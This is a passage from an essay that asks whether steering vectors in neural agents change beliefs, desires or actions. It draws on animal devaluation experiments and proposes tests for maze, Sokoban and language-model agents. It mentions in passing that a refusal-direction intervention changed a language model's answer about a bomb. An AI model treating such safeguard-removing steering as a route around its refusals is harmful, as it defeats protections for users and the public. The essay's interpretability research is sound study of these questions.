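However, Chen and colleagues found that mice wouldn't press a lever to turn their AgRP neurons off. Mice would press one to turn the neurons on, but only if they had learned to do so with food available, so the stimulation doesn't seem to be pleasant in itself.

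According to the researchers, the stimulation makes food more rewarding, so the mice learn to value it. They also changed whether mice preferred strawberry or orange gel by repeatedly stimulating the AgRP neurons before the mice ate the flavour they liked less. The gels contained no calories, so the mice weren't learning which flavour provided more energy.

Hunger can be unpleasant and also make food more enjoyable, so these findings don't contradict each other. But a desire for relief doesn't easily explain why mice eat so much after the stimulation stops, unless the unpleasant feeling continues too.

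### Two tests for belief and desire

A mouse that presses a lever for food seems to want food and to believe that pressing will bring it. But it might press only because it has often pressed before. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests to tell these apart:

- Belief: if the action stops causing the outcome, does the animal stop performing it?
- Desire: if the outcome loses its value, does the animal stop performing the action that leads to it?

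Many actions that look purposeful fail the belief test. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a bowl of food moved away from chicks when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept walking towards it and got food only about 30% of the time. They evidently wanted the food, but their walking didn't depend on a correct belief about how to get it.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a similar result with a pigeon. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. After a while the signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon stopped pecking. The food then returned because the pigeon had stopped, and it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

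Getting food without pecking made the pigeon start pecking again. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, this should have weakened the belief. The pigeon seems to peck at whatever signals food, regardless of what pecking achieves.

### A rat that no longer likes its reward

The test for desire is the devaluation test. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported one with rats. The experiment went roughly like this:

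1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, such as sugar pellets. They also got another kind of food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The researchers took the lever away and divided the rats into two groups. One group ate the food it had worked for and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. The other group had the injection after eating the free food. Each group came to dislike the food that preceded its illness.
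3. The researchers gave both groups the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the other group. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference.

The test works only if the lever delivers no food in the third step. If it delivered pellets that the rats now disliked, they could learn to press less from the unpleasant result of each press, without thinking about what pressing would bring. Since they got no pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. In terms of the constructed agent, the experimenter has lowered v, the value of the outcome, without changing the animal's belief about the lever.

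The rats may have avoided the lever merely because it reminded them of the pellets. An experimenter could rule this out by having rats push the same pole left for one food and right for another. If devaluing one food made the rats push less only in the direction that earned that food, dislike of the pole couldn't be the reason.

Adams found in 1982 that the result depends on how much the rats have practised. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed the lever less afterwards. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had kept their value. With enough practice, pressing had become a habit that the sight of the lever could trigger whether or not the rat wanted the pellets.

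Habits make it harder to infer desire from behaviour. The rats acquired the habit only because they once wanted the pellets, and a habit ordinarily gets the same results as a desire. Someone who watched only while the pellets were good couldn't have told which rats were pressing out of habit.

### When an animal fails the test

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief or desire on its own. An animal's behaviour also depends on its other beliefs and desires, so anyone who thinks it has a particular desire can explain a failed test by changing an assumption about the others. For instance, a rat that keeps pressing the lever might want the pellets for some other purpose, or might expect a different food. Allen and Bekoff also thought researchers designed the tests with too little attention to how animals evolved and how they live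 in the wild. Hershberger's chicks, for example, might have kept believing that walking towards food works because it still worked 30% of the time.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive, and give an example of how a test can mislead. If rats learn to work for sugar solution when hungry and are then made thirsty, their behaviour changes only if they have previously consumed sugar solution and food pellets when thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might expect thirst to change how much the rats want the solution, see no change in their behaviour, and conclude that they weren't acting on a desire. Similarly, if rats learn to press a lever for a new food when full, making them hungry doesn't make them press more unless they have already eaten that food when hungry. Rats apparently have to learn from experience what a food is worth to them in each state.

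Heyes and Dickinson mainly reply that the objection can be used to protect any claim about an animal's mind from evidence. People tend to see purposes even in a sunflower turning towards the sun, so claims about beliefs and desires mean little unless some result would count against them. Heyes and Dickinson also use the pigeon to answer the point about the chicks. If occasional success sustained the belief, pecking should have returned after pecking brought food, but it returned after the pigeon got food by not pecking. On evolution, they reply that natural selection can make behaviour suit an animal's usual surroundings without the animal working anything out, so experimenters have to test the animal in surroundings where its usual behaviour fails.

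This is a good reply, but it supports conclusions from passing the tests better than those from failing them. A rat that stops pressing as soon as its reward loses value is behaving as we would expect if it pressed to get that reward, and habit wouldn't explain this. A rat that keeps pressing may be acting out of habit, or may not have learned what the food is now worth. Even if its pressing is a habit, the rat still has other desires and will turn down the pellets.

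Chen and colleagues didn't devalue the pellets, so their experiment doesn't show whether the stimulation made the mice want food or made a habit of pressing more vigorous. A devaluation test could help distinguish the two. An experimenter could train mice to press one lever for one food and another lever for a different food, make one of the foods unpleasant, then stimulate the AgRP neurons and offer both levers without delivering any food. If the mice mainly pressed the lever for the food they still liked, the stimulation would be working through a desire for a particular outcome. If they pressed both levers equally, habit would be a likely explanation, provided that they had already eaten a little of each food after stimulation and so could have learned how much they liked it in that state.

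## Which pattern of results would favour a desire reading

Each of the cases so far lacks several tests, such as the devaluation test on the mice. How much this matters depends on what the three readings predict for each test and which tests researchers have run.

### What each test can show

Suppose a vector makes an agent head for some cheese. The readings predict the following while the vector is active:

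| Test | World-model reading | Desire reading | Action reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: move the cheese, so that reaching it takes different movements | Works if the information still applies | Works wherever the cheese is | Same movements as before |
| Judgements: ask the agent about its surroundings, or offer side bets | Answers change | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| Trade-offs: offer certain cheese against better and better rivals | Takes the same rivals as before | Holds out for a better rival | Takes the same rivals as before |
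| Devaluation: make the cheese worthless | Effect disappears | Depends on the desire | Effect persists |
| Information: let the agent pay to find out if the cheese is there | Usually pays less | Pays as much or more | Depends on the case |
| New means: block the usual way to the cheese | Finds another way | Finds another way | Repeats the movement or gives up |
| Normal range: use only activations the network produces itself | Effect survives | Effect survives | Effect survives |

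Transfer and new means mainly test the action reading, since a misinformed agent can be as resourceful as one with a new want.

An agent may also fail to find a new way because it lacks the ability, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone. Successful runs need a control too. In one of that study's grids, a language model needed a key to open a door blocking the way to its goal, and it fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. So if a steered agent fetches a key to reach cheese behind a door, the experimenter should check that it mostly leaves the key alone when there is no door.

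Asking the model questions about the world separates the world-model reading from the other two, but only for the beliefs the researcher thinks to ask about, and the answers can depend on the wording. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who had tried only that prompt would have thought the edit had failed.

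Trade-offs are the best single test for a desire, because becoming surer that the cheese is there makes no difference to an agent that is already certain of getting it. The experimenter should offer more than one alternative to the cheese. Suppose that without the vector the agent values the cheese as much as 10 seeds or 5 sips of water, and that each extra seed or sip is worth as much as the last, so a sip is worth 2 seeds. With the vector, the agent gives up the cheese only for more than 16 seeds. If it wants the cheese more, it should also require more than 8 sips. If it still gives up the cheese for anything over 5 sips, the vector has made seeds less attractive without changing the value of the cheese. Even if the agent requires more of both, the cause could be a false belief that this piece of cheese is unusually large, so the experimenter would also have to check how large the agent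 believes it is.

Devaluation exposes habits and fixed movements, which continue even when the outcome is worthless. The desire reading makes different predictions for different desires. If the vector makes the agent hungry, making the cheese disgusting should stop the agent from seeking it. If the vector makes the agent value cheese for its own sake, it may restore the value the experimenter removed, in which case the agent will keep going to the cheese. This would look like a habit, but the experimenter could tell the two apart by moving the cheese and checking whether the agent follows it.

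An agent that becomes more confident of finding cheese usually has less reason to look first, but this depends on its earlier belief. If the constructed agent at the fork had started with a probability of 0.1, a look would have been worth only 0.4 to it. Raising the probability to 0.5 would make the look worth 2, so a change of belief can also give an agent more reason to look.

The last test favours none of the readings over the others. It is there to catch vectors that work only through hidden pathways.

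### What researchers have tested

In the next table, "passed" means the result matched the desire reading's prediction, and "failed" means it did not. In the last column, "passed" would mean that normal activations are enough to produce the effect.

| Intervention | Transfer | Judgements | Trade-offs | Devaluation | Information | New means | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector, subtracted | mixed | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run | mixed |
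| Top-right vector, added | mixed | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run | mixed |
| Cheese-tracking channels, clamped or resampled | passed | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run | mixed |
| Offset in the key-collecting agent | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run | failed |
| Harmfulness direction | not run | failed | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run |
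| Refusal direction | not run | mixed | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| Current in monkeys' area MT | passed | failed | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| Hunger neurons in mice | passed | not run | mixed | not run | not run | not run | not run |

Some of these entries are debatable. The cheese vector works with different walls but not with cheese in a different place, and the top-right vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large one. At the starting square, both vectors reproduce activations that the network has on a real picture, but nobody has checked the other squares. Mini and colleagues found that clamping seven of the cheese-tracking channels made the mouse more likely to reach a target, however far the target was from the path to the top right, so these channels pass the transfer test. Resampling them also changes the mouse's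 choices. Each resampled value is normal on its own, but the combination may not be. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* acknowledges that the offset takes the network outside its normal states.

The refusal direction has a mixed result because it changed the answer about the bomb but not the one about the cake. The mice also have a mixed result for trade-offs, because they kept working for pellets as the number of lever presses required for each one rose, but the researchers did not offer them a rival food or drink.

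Three columns are empty, and no artificial network has an entry for trade-offs. The results for the maze vectors therefore don't refute the desire reading, but they give it little support over the world-model reading. The harmfulness direction and the current in MT provide better evidence, because researchers ran a test that could distinguish a changed belief from a changed desire, and both results fit a changed belief.

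### The strongest patterns

The best evidence for a desire would be a single vector that produced all of the following results. The steered agent would go to the cheese wherever it was, by routes it had not used before, and fetch a key only if a locked door was in the way. Steering would not change its answers or bets about the maze and the cheese. The agent would give up more of every other good for guaranteed cheese, in consistent proportions, and the amount would increase smoothly with the vector's strength. It would stop performing an action once it learned that the action no longer brought cheese. Activations would stay in their normal range throughout. A false belief or a fixed movement could explain some of these results, but it is hard to see how either could explain them all.

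This would show that the vector changes what the agent wants, but it wouldn't be enough to conclude that the vector encodes the want. Mice kept eating after stimulation of their hunger neurons had stopped, so an intervention can change a want without encoding it. The experimenter would also have to show that the agent uses the same direction when nobody is steering it. If the agent faces the same scene twice and pursues the cheese only once, its activations should lie further along the vector when it pursues the cheese, and removing that component should end the pursuit. The case for a desire reading would be stronger if related vectors made the agent pursue other things, such as water, with the same flexibility.

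The strongest evidence against a desire reading would be the reversal proposed for the maze network. In that reversal, the agent comes to dislike cheese without any chance to learn a new response to the vector, and the vector that used to draw it to a place now keeps it away. The case against a desire reading would be stronger if the vector also changed the agent's bets about the cheese but not what it would give up for cheese it was sure to get. The best evidence for an action reading would be that the agent makes the same movement after the cheese has moved and after the cheese has lost its value.

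### Tests that need a memory

The maze network and the key-collecting agent have no memory, so some of these tests can't be run on them in the usual form. In the devaluation test, the rats first learned to work for a food and then learned that it had become bad. A network without memory can learn this only through retraining, which changes the weights that produce the behaviour.

An experimenter could instead train a new network on mazes with coloured borders, in which cheese brings a reward if the border is blue and a penalty if it is red. Changing the border from blue to red would then devalue the cheese at once. But the network would have learned about both colours in training, so the test wouldn't show that it could combine things it had learned separately. And a vector that made the mouse pursue cheese in red mazes might work by making the network see the border as blue. If a memoryless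 network's desires vary, they vary with something in the picture, so misperceiving that thing will look like a new desire.

Information-seeking has a similar problem. The maze network sees the whole maze, so it has nothing to find out. If the experimenter hid the cheese, looking would help only if whatever it revealed stayed visible. The language model study with the key and the door used fully visible grids to avoid complications from memory and uncertain perception. This made it easier to compare the model's moves with the best ones, but it left the model no reason to look for anything. The researchers had found that language models did badly in partly hidden grids, often going back over the same ground, so a steered model that failed to look might just be bad at exploring.

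A memoryless network can respond to a blocked path if the wall appears in the picture it receives. If a door looks open but blocks the mouse, the picture stays the same after each attempt, and so do the probabilities of the mouse's actions. The mouse may move away by chance, but it can't learn from the failure to try another route. The mazes that Mini and colleagues used also have only one direct route to each square. Transfer, trade-offs and checks on the range of activations don't require memory, and side bets wouldn't either if the network had learned to place them from the picture.

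### Wants that no vector encodes

Someone might object that desires aren't the kind of thing a vector could encode. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. Roughly, an agent desires P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if its beliefs were true. It believes P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true. On this dispositional account, a desire is a pattern in what the agent would do in many situations and requires no particular internal structure. A vector could then give an agent a new desire without encoding it, just as salted peanuts can make someone want a drink without encoding that desire.

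This is close to how Turner uses the word "motivation", and PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use "desire" for any mental state that motivates.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* trained probes to predict the likely goals of an agent that plays Craftax, a game of survival and crafting, from its activations. The probes did no better than probes trained on the agent's observations alone, and steering with their vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher then retrained copies of the agent to pursue particular goals, such as killing cows. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of a copy's roughly five million weights into the original agent made it do as well as the copy at the new task. The transplant therefore changed what the agent pursued, even though the probes had found no sign of a goal in its activations. However, the researcher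 thinks it may only have strengthened reflexes, such as gathering coal when coal is near, which would fit the action reading better.

The best reply is to accept the dispositional account, which still distinguishes beliefs from desires. If clamping a channel makes the mouse walk to an empty square, the mouse may have a new desire to be there, or it may be doing what would get it cheese if the cheese were there. On Stalnaker's definitions, which of these is right depends on what the mouse would do in other situations, and the tests are meant to find that out.

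The account also leaves open how a particular system produces its dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Smallville, a simulated town whose agents store their goals and observations as English sentences and use a language model to plan from them. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents. In this agent, one stored sentence encodes a goal and others record what the agent has seen. A neural network may or may not separate goals from observations in a similar way, and we can find out only by studying that network.

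The account has critics as well. Warren Quinn imagined a state that disposed him to turn on every radio he saw that was off. Chris Heathwood would say that such a man may want to turn on radios in a behavioural sense without being genuinely attracted to doing it. Other theories, which Tim Schroeder describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make pleasure or learning from rewards essential to desire. The result of stimulating hunger neurons fits a learning theory, since it changed which flavour the mice came to prefer, but a network with fixed weights learns nothing from the outcomes of steering.

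### States that both describe and direct

If a system is too simple to have beliefs or desires, it may be a mistake to ask which of the two a vector encodes. The maze network's cheese-tracking channels may be what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu states, which describe the world and direct action at the same time.

An experimenter can check this by giving the network a second use for the description. In the network with coloured borders, the same channel might guide the mouse towards cheese in blue mazes and away from it in red ones. The channel would then describe where the cheese is, and something else would determine whether the mouse approaches or avoids it. If the network instead used separate sets of channels for approach and avoidance, each set could well be a pushmi-pullyu representation.

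In the original maze network, the state may be as much a record of the cheese's location as an instruction to go there, which would not vindicate the desire reading. Artiga argues that theories like Millikan's make every representation a pushmi-pullyu state, one that both describes and directs. Even if that is right, states would still differ in how freely they combine with others, and the second use would measure that difference.

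### Solving for both at once

An agent's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its desires, so behaviour alone may never show which of them has changed. Stalnaker defines each in terms of the other. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings using only the stranger's behaviour. As Chalmers notes, theories that identify mental states by what they lead to often leave several interpretations open. According to the research on grid worlds, behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, always acts optimally for its goal and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the researcher can design those environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

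It would be hard to establish by decoding that the vector encodes a goal. We can train a probe to detect cheese at the top left because we know where the cheese was in each picture. To train a probe for goals in the same way, we would need to know what the agent wanted in each case, which is what we are trying to find out. Chalmers makes a similar point about extending probes from beliefs to goals.

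The question in a steering experiment, however, is easier than Davidson's. As with the side bets, the researcher compares the same agent with and without the vector, so many mistakes about its other wants cancel out. Several tests together can also settle what a single test can't, as two equations can settle two unknowns.

Researchers can also look inside the network. David Lewis's version of the problem starts from all the physical facts about a person, which nobody has, but researchers can record every activation in a small network. They can then hold fixed the state that seems to carry a belief and test whether the vector still changes behaviour. In some networks they may find only a combined score for each action, with no separate belief or desire behind it, in which case the vector changed neither.

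### Editing a plan

A vector might also encode a plan, as distinct from the current state of the world or the agent's goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent's network has a memory because it carries activations over from one step to the next. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Before the agent moved, the predictions for the whole board often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

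The researchers then built puzzles with a short and a long way to the solution. The agent normally took the short one. To change this, they used the vectors the probes had learned:

1. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route.
2. They added the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken that step or pushed the box that way.
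3. They counted a success if the agent still solved the puzzle but did it the long way.

When the agent had to take the longer route, steering succeeded in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. When it had to push a box the long way round, steering succeeded in 56–81%. Random vectors of about the same size succeeded in 4–34% of cases on average.

The agent still got all the boxes onto their targets, so its goal seems to have stayed the same. A belief that the short route was blocked would have produced the same detour, and probes for walls could help rule out that explanation. But the vectors came from probes for the agent's future moves, so a changed plan is the more natural explanation. Millikan suggests that human intentions both direct people's actions and describe their future, so that they can plan around it. For example, someone who has decided to catch the 9.15 train will arrange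 lunch on the assumption that she will be on it.

This shows that the three readings leave something out, but we can still tell a plan from a desire, because the agent has a plan for the sake of something else. Suppose the experimenter steers the agent until the new plan has formed, stops adding the vectors, and then walls off the long route. If only the plan has changed, the agent should go back to the short route and solve the puzzle. If it now wants the long route for its own sake, it should go as far along it as it can, even if that leaves a box off its target. Bush and colleagues give examples of the unsteered agent changing its plans when walls appear or disappear, so it should be able to cope with the new wall. The experimenter would also need to check that the plan lasts without the vectors when there is no wall. Otherwise, the agent might return to the short route only because the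 steering had worn off.
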